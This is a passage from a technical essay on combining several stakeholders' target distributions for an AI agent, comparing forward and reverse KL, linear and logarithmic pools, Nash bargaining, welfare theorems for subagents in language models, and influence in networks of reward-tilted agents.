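The parks committee is better by reverse KL because it has a 40 per cent chance of building something that one stakeholder strongly opposes, compared with 90 per cent for the buildings committee. The buildings committee is better by forward KL because it gives each stakeholder's favourite a good chance of being built.

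In the bottom row, a designer has averaged the targets and given the result to a standard agent. This is an easy mistake to make, because most agents minimise reverse KL, which is the wrong divergence for the linear pool. The agent picks the buildings committee, although the parks committee gives the stakeholders a lower average reverse KL. The agent minimises KL(q||p_lin), which can never exceed the weighted average of the stakeholders' reverse KLs but can be far below it. Here it is 0.025 while that average is 1.083, so a low divergence from the linear pool does not show that any stakeholder is satisfied.

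With full control, using the wrong pool raises the average KL divergence by about 0.127 in either direction, from 0.837 to 0.964 for reverse KL and from 0.474 to 0.602 for forward KL. Both increases equal KL(p_lin||p_log), as substituting each pool into the other's identity shows.

A designer can also set a limit on each stakeholder's divergence instead of fixing weights. *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (2025) does this to keep one image-generating model close to several others. As with fixed weights, limits on reverse KL lead to a weighted product of the models, and limits on forward KL lead to a weighted mixture. The optimisation determines the weights, giving more weight to models whose limits are harder to meet.

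### Why the product of experts is sharper

Writing Z_prod for the normalising sum of the product of experts and expanding the logarithms as before gives

KL(q||p_prod) = Σ_i KL(q||p_i) + (n − 1) H(q) + log Z_prod

An agent that pursues the product therefore minimises the stakeholders' total reverse KL plus n − 1 times its own entropy. The added term is in effect a penalty on variety that no stakeholder asked for, and it cancels all but one of the n entropy bonuses in the total KL.

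With two stakeholders, the effect is small. The logarithmic pool has a total reverse KL of 1.674 and an entropy of 1.084, which add up to 2.758. The product has a slightly higher total reverse KL (1.705) but a lower entropy (1.038), so its sum is lower, at 2.743. The agent makes the stakeholders slightly worse off, as measured by total reverse KL, in order to behave more predictably.

### An agent that must choose one building for certain

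The town's agent may have no way to randomise, or the council may forbid it. The agent must then produce a single building x with probability one. The entropy is zero, so reverse KL from any target p reduces to −log p(x). The agent minimises this by picking the building with the highest pooled probability.

| Building chosen for certain | Linear pool, equal weights | Linear pool, stakeholder 1 has weight 0.51 | Logarithmic pool, equal weights | Logarithmic pool, stakeholder 1 has weight 0.51 |
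|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports ground | 0.892 | 0.873 | 1.231 | 1.194 |
| Library | 0.892 | 0.911 | 1.231 | 1.268 |
| Park | 1.715 | 1.715 | 0.878 | 0.878 |

With equal weights, the linear pool leaves the sports ground and the library tied. If stakeholder 1's weight rises to 0.51, the agent always builds the sports ground, and if it falls to 0.49, the agent always builds the library. The linear pool's main attraction was that influence grew in proportion to weight, but for this agent a small change in weight reverses the outcome. The agent never builds the park, whatever the weights.

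Under the logarithmic pool, the agent goes to the park unless one stakeholder has nearly 60 per cent of the weight. Under the product of experts, it goes to the same building as under the equally weighted logarithmic pool, because the two rules differ only in how they treat entropy.

Using forward KL does not solve the linear pool's problem. If the agent builds one thing for certain, forward KL is infinite, because the linear pool gives some probability to the buildings the agent rules out. Plans that are almost certain can still be compared. If the agent gives one building a probability of 0.99 and the others 0.005 each, the stakeholders' average forward KL is 2.56 when the likely building is the sports ground or the library, and 3.78 when it is the park. The park is the worst choice by this measure because it leaves both stakeholders' favourites with almost no chance.

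Drawing a stakeholder at random and following her target also stops being equivalent to the linear pool. If the council draws the name and the agent must then build one thing for certain, it builds that person's favourite. The sports ground and the library each have a 50 per cent chance of being built, and the park's chance falls from 18 per cent to zero.

### Nash bargaining

When the agent follows the logarithmic pool and chooses one building with certainty, it picks the one with the largest weighted product of the stakeholders' probabilities. With equal weights, it picks the park, which has the largest unweighted product, 0.032. If p_i(x) measures stakeholder i's satisfaction with building x, the agent maximises a product of satisfactions.

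In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargaining parties choose the agreement with the largest product of gains. Each person's gain is her utility under the agreement minus her utility if the talks fail. A product favours even results, since a large gain for one person cannot make up for a gain of zero for another. With the logarithmic pool as its goal, the agent selects the park for much the same reason.

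However, the pool doesn't account for what happens if talks fail. In effect, it assumes that everyone's fallback satisfaction is zero. Suppose that without an agreement the council would toss a coin between the sports ground and the library, and that stakeholder i's satisfaction with outcome x equals p_i(x). Each stakeholder would then expect a satisfaction of 0.41 from refusing to agree and 0.18 from the park, so both would refuse the park.

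The two rules also treat lotteries differently. Nash's rule averages each person's utility over the possible results and then multiplies the averages. With a fallback of zero, the coin toss scores 0.41 × 0.41 = 0.168, about five times the park's 0.032. The divergence averages the logarithms instead, and on that average the park scores higher, at −1.71 against −2.07 for the coin toss. It also adds an entropy bonus that Nash's rule lacks. The comparison therefore works only for choices between outcomes that are certain.

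Even there, it depends on measuring satisfaction by probabilities. In terms of rewards, the agent follows Harsanyi's weighted sum. Doubling all of one person's utilities, including her fallback, can change which option has the highest sum, but it doesn't change the choice under Nash's rule. If stakeholder 1 doubles her rewards, the sports ground's total rises to 7.38 and the park's only to 6.59, so the logarithmic pool now selects the sports ground. Nash's rule, applied to the same rewards with each person's least favourite building as the fallback, still selects the park, because each of the other two buildings leaves somebody with no gain. The logarithmic pool therefore lacks the protection that Nash's rule gives against exaggerated rewards.

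### An agent that can produce only one peak

Limited control can also stop the linear pool from keeping conflicting wishes separate. For the footpath near the oak, the stakeholders' targets are bell curves of variance 1 centred two metres west and two metres east of the tree. The agent chooses an aim point m, and the contractor's errors spread the actual path around m in a bell curve of variance 1.

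Reverse and forward KL between two bell curves of variance 1 both equal half the squared distance between their centres. The stakeholders' average divergence is therefore (m² + 4)/2, which is smallest at m = 0, so the agent aims at the oak. The linear pool has a deep valley at the oak, but an agent that matches it by forward KL still aims there, because only that centre covers both peaks equally. If the agent can also choose the path's variance, forward KL raises it to 5. The path then runs within a metre of the oak 35 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent under the linear pool.

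An agent that minimises reverse KL from the linear pool saves the tree by aiming about 1.8 metres to one side, where the divergence is 0.62 instead of 0.94. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the same pattern for a two-peaked target and a one-peaked model, where forward KL puts the model between the peaks and reverse KL puts it near one of them. In the town, one stakeholder therefore gets almost exactly what she wanted, and her neighbour gets a path on the wrong side. With equal weights, the goal doesn't determine which of them wins, so the result could depend on where the agent's search started.

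### Zeros the agent cannot avoid

Reverse KL is infinite whenever the agent's plan gives some probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the target. Suppose stakeholder 2 vetoes the sports ground, but an appeal court could impose one, and the agent cannot reduce the chance of this below 1 per cent. Every available plan then has an infinite reverse KL from the logarithmic pool, so the agent has no basis for preferring a plan with a 1 per cent chance of a sports ground to one with a 90 per cent chance.

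Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, finds this problem in training language models on tasks where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. A natural target is the original model's distribution restricted to the right answers. But standard language models give every answer a nonzero probability, so their reverse KL from that target is infinite however well they perform. Forward KL is finite because it averages only over the right answers.

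Replacing zeros in the target with a small positive number makes reverse KL finite again. Agarwal and colleagues do this for a goal that names a single state. The size of this floor determines how heavily the divergence penalises a vetoed outcome. If the pooled target gives the sports ground a probability of one in a million, an unavoidable 1 per cent chance of that outcome adds about 0.09 to the divergence. With a floor of one in a thousand, it adds about 0.02. The agent would accept more risk of a sports ground under the higher floor if that improved the rest of the result.

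Forward KL has the opposite weakness. It is infinite when the agent cannot produce something that the target includes. Once the survey has ruled out a sports ground, every plan has an infinite forward KL from stakeholder 1's target. An agent that minimises reverse KL instead rescales the remaining probabilities. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* calls reverse KL "zero-forcing" and forward KL "zero-avoiding" for these reasons. It also describes the reverse-KL consensus as having probability only where everyone agrees. This is true when someone vetoes an option but too strong otherwise, since the logarithmic pool still gives the two contested buildings 58 per cent between them.

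### Concentration and coverage

Even when the target has no zeros, the two directions of KL penalise omissions differently. If an agent drops outcomes that have a total probability of m in the target and rescales the rest, its reverse KL is −log(1 − m). This is 0.02 if it drops the library from stakeholder 1's target, and 0.69 if it drops half the probability in any target. The forward KL is infinite in both cases. An agent can therefore abandon a hard-to-reach part of its goal under reverse KL, but must keep trying to reach it under forward KL.

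*TMPO* (2026), which trains image generators, goes further and exaggerates when it claims that under reverse KL a model can collapse onto one kind of output "without penalty". The probability taken from the abandoned outputs has to go somewhere, and reverse KL penalises the excess there. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is below δ, no outcome's probability can differ from its target by more than the square root of δ/2. A divergence of 0.02, for example, keeps every building within 10 percentage points of its pooled probability. *TMPO* presents this as a guarantee of diversity that comes with forward KL, but the inequality holds for both directions. An agent that gets close to its target by either measure will therefore cover it, and the direction becomes important when the agent cannot get close.

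Dymetman's small experiment shows how large the difference can then be. It used all 27 three-symbol strings from a three-symbol alphabet and counted a string as valid if its first and last symbols matched. The restricted model generated each symbol from only the one before it, so it could not reliably match the first and last symbols without losing variety. The standard objective, a reward for valid strings plus a reverse-KL penalty, amounts to minimising reverse KL from a target that favours valid strings more strongly as the temperature falls. Trained on this objective at a temperature of 0.1, the model gave 97 per cent of its probability to one valid string and very little to the other eight. When fitted by forward KL to the distribution over valid strings, it stayed much closer to that distribution, but only 39 per cent of its output was valid.

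If the valid strings stand for the outcomes that no stakeholder has vetoed, neither result is good. With reverse KL, the agent respects the vetoes but serves whoever likes the one outcome it settles on. With forward KL, it can still produce every acceptable outcome but breaks a veto 61 per cent of the time. Dymetman regards the collapse onto one outcome as a general tendency but does not claim to have proved it. He also cites Kruszewski and others (2026) on divergences between the two directions, which allow a gradual trade-off between validity and variety. A designer could use one of these for stakeholders, but neither identity would then apply and the right pool would be different.

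The direction also affects an agent that could reach the target but has to learn how. *FlowCPO* (2026) explains that reverse KL weights errors by the model's current behaviour, so parts of the target that the model rarely visits have little effect, while forward KL weights errors by the target. Suppose the town's agent keeps an adjustable score for each building and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. It is learning to match the logarithmic pool, but currently chooses the sports ground 99.8 per cent of the time and the other two 0.1 per cent each. As the park's score rises from its current value, forward KL initially falls at a rate of 0.415 per unit, and reverse KL at only 0.007. The incentive to raise the park's score is therefore nearly sixty times weaker under reverse KL, although both directions eventually lead to the same target. *Uniform-Correct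 Policy Optimization* (2026), which tries to give all correct answers equal probability, uses forward KL for this reason.

Forward KL is usually harder to compute than reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that standard training on a model's own outputs uses reverse KL because it needs samples only from the model, while forward KL needs samples from the target. The paper's own method avoids sampling from the full target by comparing probabilities within groups of the model's outputs. Sampling from a linear pool is easier if each stakeholder can supply examples of what she wants. Training a model to give high probability to a weighted mixture of those examples minimises forward KL from the linear pool, without needing a formula for the pool. This does not work for the logarithmic pool, because mixing the stakeholders' examples does not produce samples from it.

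More coverage does not always give better results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL in training a small language model to solve mathematics problems. Reverse KL did better, probably because forward KL kept more variety than the task needed. A mathematics problem usually needs only one correct answer, so losing the alternatives does little harm. Losing them does more harm when a town's residents want a mixture of buildings, because the alternatives are part of the goal.

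These experiments are also only indirect evidence about pooled goals, because most of them use KL as a penalty that keeps a model near its starting point while a reward pulls it elsewhere. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that the penalty then helps define the target. When the penalty is weak, the target tends to concentrate its probability on few outputs, whichever direction of KL is used. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a formula for the reverse-KL case. If the original model uses a strategy 1 per cent of the time, and that strategy's reward exceeds every other's by ten times the temperature, the target gives it at least 99.5 per cent of the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to concentrate comes from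 maximising average reward, and that a KL penalty only pushes against it.

A pooled target can be concentrated in the same way before the agent acts. With ten residents of each type, the product of experts gives the park a probability of 99.8 per cent, so an agent that matches this target closely under either forward or reverse KL will almost always build the park. Switching to forward KL can stop an agent from neglecting parts of its target, but it can't restore variety that the pooling rule has removed.

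## Whether every stakeholder can gain from pooling

In the examples so far, pooling conflicting targets has always involved some loss, because no single distribution can bring every stakeholder's divergence to zero. Lee and colleagues, however, use a different measure and prove that a pool can leave every member of a group better off than if the agent followed that member's distribution alone. This happens only under logarithmic pooling and only for some groups. Whether stakeholders actually benefit depends on what the measure counts as being better off.

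### Measuring gains with a log score

The framework treats an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, each with probability above zero. Lee and colleagues developed it to describe AI models as combinations of hidden "subagents". In a language model, the outcomes are the possible next tokens, and a subagent might be a helpful or a hostile persona. Many neural networks add up scores from several parts, then exponentiate and rescale the total. Lee and colleagues identify this process with logarithmic pooling.

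A member's welfare under an achieved distribution q is the average of log p_i, or her log score. This is the reward part of reverse KL without the entropy bonus. Her gain from q is

G_i(q) = Σ q(x) log p_i(x) − Σ p_i(x) log p_i(x)

where the second sum is her score if the agent follows her target alone. Expanding the logarithms gives

G_i(q) = H(p_i) − H(q) − KL(q||p_i)

Since the divergence is never negative, a member can gain only if q has lower entropy than her own target.

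In the town, each stakeholder scores −0.565 alone, −1.92 under the logarithmic pool and −2.00 under the linear pool, so both lose under either rule. No other plan would help both of them. Their scores add up to −3.43 if the park is certain to be built and −4.14 if either of the other buildings is. The total for any lottery is a weighted average of these, so it is at most −3.43, which is below the −1.13 they total alone.

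Lee and colleagues also consider a looser version, in which a member's welfare need not be connected to her distribution. Everyone can then gain even with two outcomes. In their construction, each member is nearly certain of one outcome but values a different one. That makes sense if the distribution is a forecast, but a target distribution already represents what the stakeholder wants. Their main theorems, which measure welfare by log p_i, are therefore more relevant here.

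### Two outcomes are not enough

Suppose the town has to choose between a sports ground and a library. Stakeholder i wants the sports ground with probability x_i, and the pool gives it probability x. Her gain simplifies to

G_i = (x − x_i) log [x_i / (1 − x_i)]

The logarithm is positive if she prefers the sports ground and negative if she prefers the library, so she gains only if the pool moves further towards the option she prefers. The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the two stakeholders' odds, so x lies strictly between x_1 and x_2 whenever they differ.

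If the stakeholders favour different buildings, both lose, because the pool gives the building each of them likes less a higher probability than their own target does. If they favour the same building, the more moderate one gains and the more extreme one loses. For example, targets of 0.6 and 0.9 for the sports ground have a logarithmic pool of 0.786. The first stakeholder gains 0.075 and the second loses 0.250. A stakeholder with a target of one half neither gains nor loses, but the other still loses.

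The same argument rules out a shared gain under the linear pool, which also lies between the two targets. But with more than two outcomes, the two rules differ.

### Averaging always leaves someone worse off

Under the linear pool, the weighted sum of the gains is negative unless all the targets are identical. To see this, write stakeholder i's gain as

G_i = Σ_x [p_lin(x) − p_i(x)] log p_i(x) = Σ_j w_j Σ_x [p_j(x) − p_i(x)] log p_i(x)

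The second step holds because the weights sum to one. Now multiply each gain by w_i and add them up. Each pair of stakeholders i and j contributes two terms, which combine into

−w_i w_j Σ_x [p_i(x) − p_j(x)] [log p_i(x) − log p_j(x)]

The sum over x is KL(p_i||p_j) + KL(p_j||p_i), the symmetric KL divergence between the two targets. Writing it as J_ij gives

Σ_i w_i G_i = −½ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j J_ij

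with the factor of one half because the double sum counts each pair twice. If any two stakeholders with positive weights have different targets, the right side is negative, so at least one gain must be negative. In the town, J_12 is 5.75 and the average gain is −1.44, the difference between −2.00 and −0.565.

The proof by Lee and colleagues reaches the same total by another route. They write the weighted gains as

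Σ w_i H(p_i) − H(p_lin) − Σ w_i KL(p_lin||p_i)

and use the fact that a mixture of different distributions has more entropy than its components have on average. The first two terms together equal minus the average forward KL, and the last is minus the average reverse KL. In the town these averages are 0.474 and 0.964, which again add up to 1.44.

The stakeholder with the sharpest (lowest-entropy) target loses under every linear pool that gives any weight to a stakeholder with a different target. If an agent follows the pool by drawing one stakeholder at random and draws j, stakeholder i's gain is H(p_i) − H(p_j) − KL(p_j||p_i). When i has the lowest entropy, this is negative whenever p_j differs from p_i. A stakeholder with a flatter target may gain if another stakeholder's target is similar but sharper.

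Lee and colleagues offer a similar intuition based on random dictatorship, in which a member whose preferences oppose everyone else's can do great harm if she is drawn. Strong opposition makes the losses larger, but the proof requires only that the targets differ.

### Multiplying can benefit everyone

The logarithmic pool can avoid this result because it can have less entropy than any of the targets. Suppose the two stakeholders' targets are (0.449999, 0.000001, 0.55) and (0.000001, 0.449999, 0.55). Both now like the park best, and each gives almost nothing to a different one of the other two buildings. The logarithmic pool gives the park 99.8 per cent, and each person's score rises from −0.688 to −0.614.

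Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist for any number of members and any set of weights, as long as no one has all the weight. In their construction, every member gives most of her probability to one shared outcome and a small probability ε to a private outcome of her own. With n members, she gives only ε to the power n + 1 to each of the others' private outcomes. Multiplication nearly eliminates the private outcomes, because all but one member give each of them so little probability.

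For small ε, each member's target has entropy of roughly ε log(1/ε), while the pool has much less. The pool's divergence from each target is only of order ε. Since log(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks, the fall in entropy exceeds the divergence once ε is small enough. The construction uses n + 1 outcomes, but three are enough for a group of any size, since several members can have the same target.

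With two stakeholders and ε = 0.1, the construction gives the target (0.10, 0.001, 0.899) and its mirror image. The table compares the results for these targets with those for the town's original targets and the example above. In each case, the second stakeholder's target is the mirror image of the one shown, so both stakeholders get the same results.

| | (0.80, 0.02, 0.18) | (0.10, 0.001, 0.899) | (0.449999, 0.000001, 0.55) |
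|---|---|---|---|
| Log score alone | −0.565 | −0.333 | −0.688 |
| Log score under the logarithmic pool | −1.921 | −0.204 | −0.614 |
| Log score under the linear pool | −2.004 | −0.561 | −3.617 |
| Log score if the park is certain | −1.715 | −0.106 | −0.598 |
| Park's share in the logarithmic pool | 0.416 | 0.978 | 0.998 |
| Reverse KL from own target, logarithmic pool | 0.837 | 0.084 | 0.595 |

The third column shows how much the gain can depend on very small probabilities. If each stakeholder gave her least favourite building a probability of one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a million, both would still gain. At one in ten thousand, both would lose slightly, scoring −0.703 under the pool and −0.689 alone. The pool would then give each contested building a probability of about 1.2 per cent, which lowers each stakeholder's score heavily because the log probability she assigns to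 her least favourite is −9.2. Lee and colleagues prove that a shared gain survives sufficiently small changes, but in this example raising these probabilities by less than one in ten thousand is enough to remove it.

Members who nearly agree aren't guaranteed to all gain either. If every member's target differs only slightly from the pool, those with flatter targets tend to gain and those with sharper targets tend to lose. To a first approximation, the weighted gains and losses cancel out, so Lee and colleagues conclude that not everyone in such a group can gain, except possibly when all the first-order changes are zero.

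### Groups that no weights can satisfy

Changing the weights doesn't always let every stakeholder gain. Suppose three residents each give a different building 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. Whichever building the agent chooses, one resident's log score is −0.105 and the other two residents score −3.00 each, for a total of −6.10. Any lottery over the buildings has the same expected total. If each resident's expected score is instead computed under their own distribution, the total is −1.18. At least one resident must therefore do worse under pooling than alone, whatever the weights or pooling rule.

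Lee and colleagues prove their incompatibility theorem with targets of this kind. They keep every weight above a small minimum and make the targets sharp enough that the weighted gains are negative. Adding the residents' scores equally makes both steps unnecessary. The town's original targets are incompatible for the same reason, since under any plan the two scores add up to far less than the total the residents would get separately.

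Even when every stakeholder gains from pooling, individual people can lose if a stakeholder is itself a group. Suppose the stakeholder with the target (0.10, 0.001, 0.899) is a residents' association with two equally weighted members. One member's target is about (0.909, 0.009, 0.082), and the other's gives the park nearly 99.9 per cent. The logarithmic pool of their targets is the association's target. When the association pools with the other stakeholder, its score rises from −0.333 to −0.204. But both members do worse than if the agent followed their own target alone. The first member's score falls from −0.334 to −2.50, and the second member's falls from −0.009 to −0.199.

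Lee and colleagues prove that a group can gain while one of its parts loses, even though dividing the group into those parts leaves the overall pool unchanged. A designer who checks only whether every organisation gains could therefore miss people within them who lose.

### What the log score rewards

Like any reward without an entropy bonus, the log score is highest when the best outcome is certain. A move away from a stakeholder's stated proportions therefore raises the score if it makes her favourite outcome likely enough.

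Gaining from pooling has little to do with compromise. Lee and colleagues prove that a stakeholder who pools her distribution with a sharpened copy of it always gains, unless her distribution is uniform. Suppose stakeholder 1 pools with a neighbour whose target is (0.951, 0.001, 0.048), which comes from the same rewards at half the temperature. The pool gives the sports ground about 90 per cent, and stakeholder 1's score rises from −0.565 to −0.380. If she wanted sports grounds on eighty of a hundred sites, she would now get them on about ninety, and her log score would still be higher.

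The product of experts can raise both people's scores even when they have the same target and nothing to negotiate. If both targets are (0.80, 0.02, 0.18), the product sharpens them and raises each score from −0.565 to −0.297. Both people can also gain when there are only two outcomes. With targets of 0.6 and 0.9, the product is 0.931, higher than either, and the two people gain 0.134 and 0.068. The impossibility theorem for two outcomes does not rule this out because it applies only when the exponents sum to one.

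The log score can rise even when nobody has any preferences. The two indifferent residents left their targets at the baseline q0 = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), yet the product of experts raises each one's log score from −1.04 to −0.92. Averaging log [p_i(x)/q0(x)] instead would avoid this, because that quantity is zero for every building when a resident has no preference.

### The case for the log score

Lee and colleagues justify the log score by how neural networks learn. Language models are trained mainly to maximise the log probability they assign to their training text, so the paper treats log probability as the utility that a network implicitly maximises. It also appeals to the correspondence between utilities and distributions, and to active inference.

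The argument from training is weaker than it looks, because training and the welfare comparison vary different things. Training adjusts the model's distribution to fit a fixed text, so the best result is a distribution that matches the text, including its variety. The welfare comparison holds the distribution fixed and varies the outcomes, which makes the single most probable outcome the best result. Similarly, paying a weather forecaster according to her log score gives her a reason to forecast accurately, but no reason to want the weather she has forecast unless she can influence it.

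This objection raises the question of whether a trained network contains members whose welfare is log p_i, though the proofs still hold for any such members. Ren, Lee and Kondor, in *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, looked for evidence in three trained language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B). They divided each model's components into groups and called a division feasible if no group had a negative gain.

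Ren and colleagues found feasible random divisions fairly easily in Llama, rarely in Pythia and never in Gemma. A genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate solutions, found a feasible division in all but one of the trained-model settings they tested. Feasibility collapsed when they scrambled the models' parameters, so the gains depend on structure the models learn. Ren and colleagues leave open whether that structure consists of subagents or is only a more general kind of coherence. Either way, the experiment can't show that a gain in log score makes a person better off.

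### Which reading of a target fits the theorem

If p_i is a target to match, as it is under the frequency and lottery readings, no pool can be better for stakeholder i than following p_i alone, because that already reduces the divergence from p_i to zero.

If there are a hundred sites, the stakeholder with the target (0.449999, 0.000001, 0.55) is asking for 55 parks and 45 sports grounds. The logarithmic pool would give her almost only parks. Her log score improves, but her reverse KL rises from zero to 0.595. If she wanted the mixture, she is worse off, because she loses nearly all the sports grounds.

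The theorem is informative under the strength-of-preference reading. With a uniform baseline and a temperature of 1, log p_i is the stakeholder's reward plus a constant, so a gain in log score is a gain in average reward. On this scale, the same stakeholder likes the park 0.20 units more than the sports ground and about 13 units more than the library. Pooling raises her average reward by 0.07 because the agent then nearly always builds the park, which she likes best.

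That gain is small, and it exists only because the pool is compared with an agent that randomises. An agent that maximised only her reward would always build the park, giving her a log score of −0.598, which is better than the −0.614 she gets from the pool. The theorem compares an agent that matches one person's target distribution with an agent that matches the pool. This comparison suits language models that choose tokens by sampling, but it matters less to a stakeholder whose alternative is an agent that picks her best option.

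Following one person's target alone is also unrealistic for the town, because both stakeholders have a claim on the same site. If they cannot agree on a compromise, the council might draw a name and follow that person's target, which amounts to using the linear pool. The logarithmic pool gives both stakeholders a higher log score than this draw for all three pairs of targets in the table. Under the strength-of-preference reading, both stakeholders in the original town would therefore accept the logarithmic pool over the draw, even though each would prefer the agent to follow only her own target.

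## Weights, intensity and strategic reporting

The weights in a pooling rule do not fully determine how much each stakeholder counts. The logarithmic pool adds up the stakeholders' rewards, scaling each in proportion to w_i/β_i, the stakeholder's weight divided by her temperature. Halving her temperature therefore has the same effect as doubling her exponent. Suppose stakeholder 1 squares each number in her target and rescales, which gives (0.951, 0.001, 0.048). Her ranking of the buildings and her official weight of one half stay the same.

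| | Sports ground | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, original targets | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Linear pool, stakeholder 1 squared | 0.486 | 0.400 | 0.114 |
| Logarithmic pool, original targets | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.416 |
| Logarithmic pool, stakeholder 1 squared | 0.546 | 0.086 | 0.368 |

Under the linear pool, squaring stakeholder 1's target changes how her half of the probability is distributed but not the size of that half, so the library's probability falls by only one percentage point. Under the logarithmic pool, it falls by more than two thirds. If she squares her target a second time, the sports ground gets 0.865 under the logarithmic pool, while under the linear pool it can never get more than 0.51. A designer who noticed the first squaring could restore the balance by cutting her weight to one third, but would first have to decide that the sharper target did not mean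 she cared more.

### Whether a sharp target shows a strong wish

There is good reason to give sharper forecasts more influence. Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of one expert who reports (0.1%, 99.9%) and another who reports (50%, 50%). The logarithmic pool is about (3%, 97%), while the plain average is about (25%, 75%). If both experts are calibrated, the first must have strong evidence and the second has none, so the pool should be close to the first expert's report.

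A target's sharpness alone does not show how much a stakeholder cares about getting it. Under the frequency reading, a sharp target means that she wants little variety, and she may not care much whether she gets it. Under the strength-of-preference reading, sharpness reflects the size of her rewards, but only relative to her temperature, which the designer cannot infer from her target. Her choices between lotteries could show that she values the park at 60 per cent of the way from the library to the sports ground, but not how large that distance is compared with the same distance for stakeholder 2. To compare the two, the designer needs evidence from outside the targets, such as how much money or waiting time each person would give up to get her favourite. These measures have their own biases, since giving up the same sum is less of a hardship for a rich person.

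Without such evidence, the designer can put everyone on a common scale by rule. One method rescales each person's rewards until the gap between her best and worst outcomes is the same for everybody. This undoes the squaring completely, but it makes each person's influence depend on which outcomes are listed. Suppose the council adds an incinerator to the list. Stakeholder 1 places it as far below the library as the library is below the sports ground. Stakeholder 2 rates it level with the sports ground, his last choice. Stakeholder 1's range doubles, so the rule halves all her rewards, while Stakeholder 2's stay the same. The library's share of the logarithmic pool rises from 0.292 to 0.438 and overtakes the park's, although neither stakeholder wants an incinerator.

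Another method adjusts each person's temperature until all the targets have the same entropy. This exaggerates the preferences of people who hardly care. A resident with the target (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) would need a temperature about 77 times lower to match stakeholder 1's entropy, and her target would become roughly (0.83, 0.08, 0.08). A completely indifferent resident has a uniform target at every temperature, so the method can't be applied to her. Equalising ranges has the same basic problem, because both methods treat everyone who has a preference as caring equally, including a resident with a slight preference and one whose house adjoins the site.

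If there are many decisions, the designer could instead give each person a fixed budget of sharpness to spread over them. People would then have a reason to save it for the decisions they care about most. But the designer would still be assuming that everyone has the same total at stake, and the budget wouldn't help a town with only one site.

A rule can also avoid the problem of scale by using only comparisons, such as whether a person prefers the park to the library. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual way of training language models on human judgments works much like this. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it ranks responses by their Borda scores, where a response's score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Strong feelings then count no more than mild ones, and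 adding a near-copy of an option can change the result. For example, if three of five residents prefer the sports ground to the library, the sports ground scores 0.6 and the library 0.4. If the council adds a second library design that everyone likes slightly less than the first, the original library wins every comparison with the new design, and its score rises to 0.7, while the sports ground stays at 0.6 and no longer ranks first.

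### Influence in a network of agents

In Vojnović's network, where each agent repeatedly averages the distributions it observes and tilts the result towards its own rewards, nobody chooses the weights. They follow from the way the agents revise. If agent i gives agent j's distribution a share a_ij of its attention, then in logarithms, apart from constants,

log q_i(next round) = Σ a_ij log q_j(this round) + r_i/β_i

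where the sum runs over j. Now imagine a walker who moves from agent to agent, choosing each next step according to the current agent's attention. In the long run, the walker spends a fraction π_i of the time at agent i. If we average the equation over the agents with the weights π_i, the attention terms pass the old average on unchanged, and each round adds

Σ (π_i/β_i) r_i

The gap between any two responses grows by the same amount every round, so all the agents end up on the response with the largest sum. Vojnović's proof requires that every agent can influence every other, directly or indirectly.

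In his three-agent example, the central agent has rewards of (6, 0, 0.3) and the other two have (0, 1, 0.5). The centre's influence is one quarter because of the pattern of attention. Each outer agent gives the centre 0.2 of its attention and keeps the rest for itself, while the centre gives them 0.6 in total. In the long run, the walker must leave the centre as often as it arrives, so the centre's influence π satisfies π × 0.6 = (1 − π) × 0.2, which gives π = 1/4.

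The centre's favourite response wins when rewards are summed but loses when only comparisons are used. In the comparison version, the centre prefers its favourite to the majority's with a probability of 0.998, about 0.5 above an even chance. Multiplying this by the centre's influence of one quarter gives 0.125. Each outer agent prefers the majority's response with a probability of only 0.73, or 0.23 above even, but together they have three quarters of the influence, which gives a larger total of 0.17.

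The sum of rewards is also easy to exploit. If the centre's true rewards were (2, 0, 0.1), its favourite would lose 0.5 to 0.75. If the centre reported triple those rewards, they would match the numbers in the example and its favourite would win. Vojnović points out that each agent normalises its own reward model and the others can't see it, so this could happen accidentally or deliberately. A rule that uses only comparisons limits the harm in either case.

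An agent can also gain influence by refusing to change. If the central agent never changes its initial distribution and the others keep observing it, each of the others ends up with a probability of 0.71 on the centre's favourite response and 0.26 on its own favourite. Because an outer agent gives the centre a fifth of its attention, it counts its own reward five times, but this comes to only 5, compared with 6 for the centre.

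Vojnović tested the sum-of-rewards result with three copies of a small language model, each trained to favour a different quality that human raters had scored. In one run, the central model received the least attention but had a temperature a quarter of the others', so the weights π_i/β_i were 1, 0.375 and 0.375. In the other run, the temperatures were equal, and attention alone gave the central model a weight of 0.70, against 0.15 for each of the others. The weighted sum and a plain sum of rewards favoured different answers on 220 of the 400 prompts in the first run and 234 in the second. After 25 rounds, the models collectively favoured the answer with the larger weighted sum on 94 per cent of these prompts in the first run and 93 per cent in the second.

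The theory was better at predicting which answer would win than how quickly it would win. The correlation between the predicted and measured speeds was 0.64 in one run and 0.77 in the other. The models also chose only between two given answers, and their rewards came from different qualities rather than from different people. The experiment therefore supports the formula for influence, but it doesn't show whether that influence is fair.

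### Why a track record cannot set the weights

Statisticians often learn weights from data instead of arguing about them. Neyman and Roughgarden's method starts with equal weights for the experts. After each event, it adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the pooled forecast's logarithmic loss, which is −log of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If the experts are calibrated, the average loss per event approaches that of the best fixed weights. No method can guarantee this without calibration, because an expert with at least half the weight might give a probability of exp(−T) to something that then happens, where T is the number of events. The pool would lose at least about T/2 on that one event, which is too much for later events to offset.

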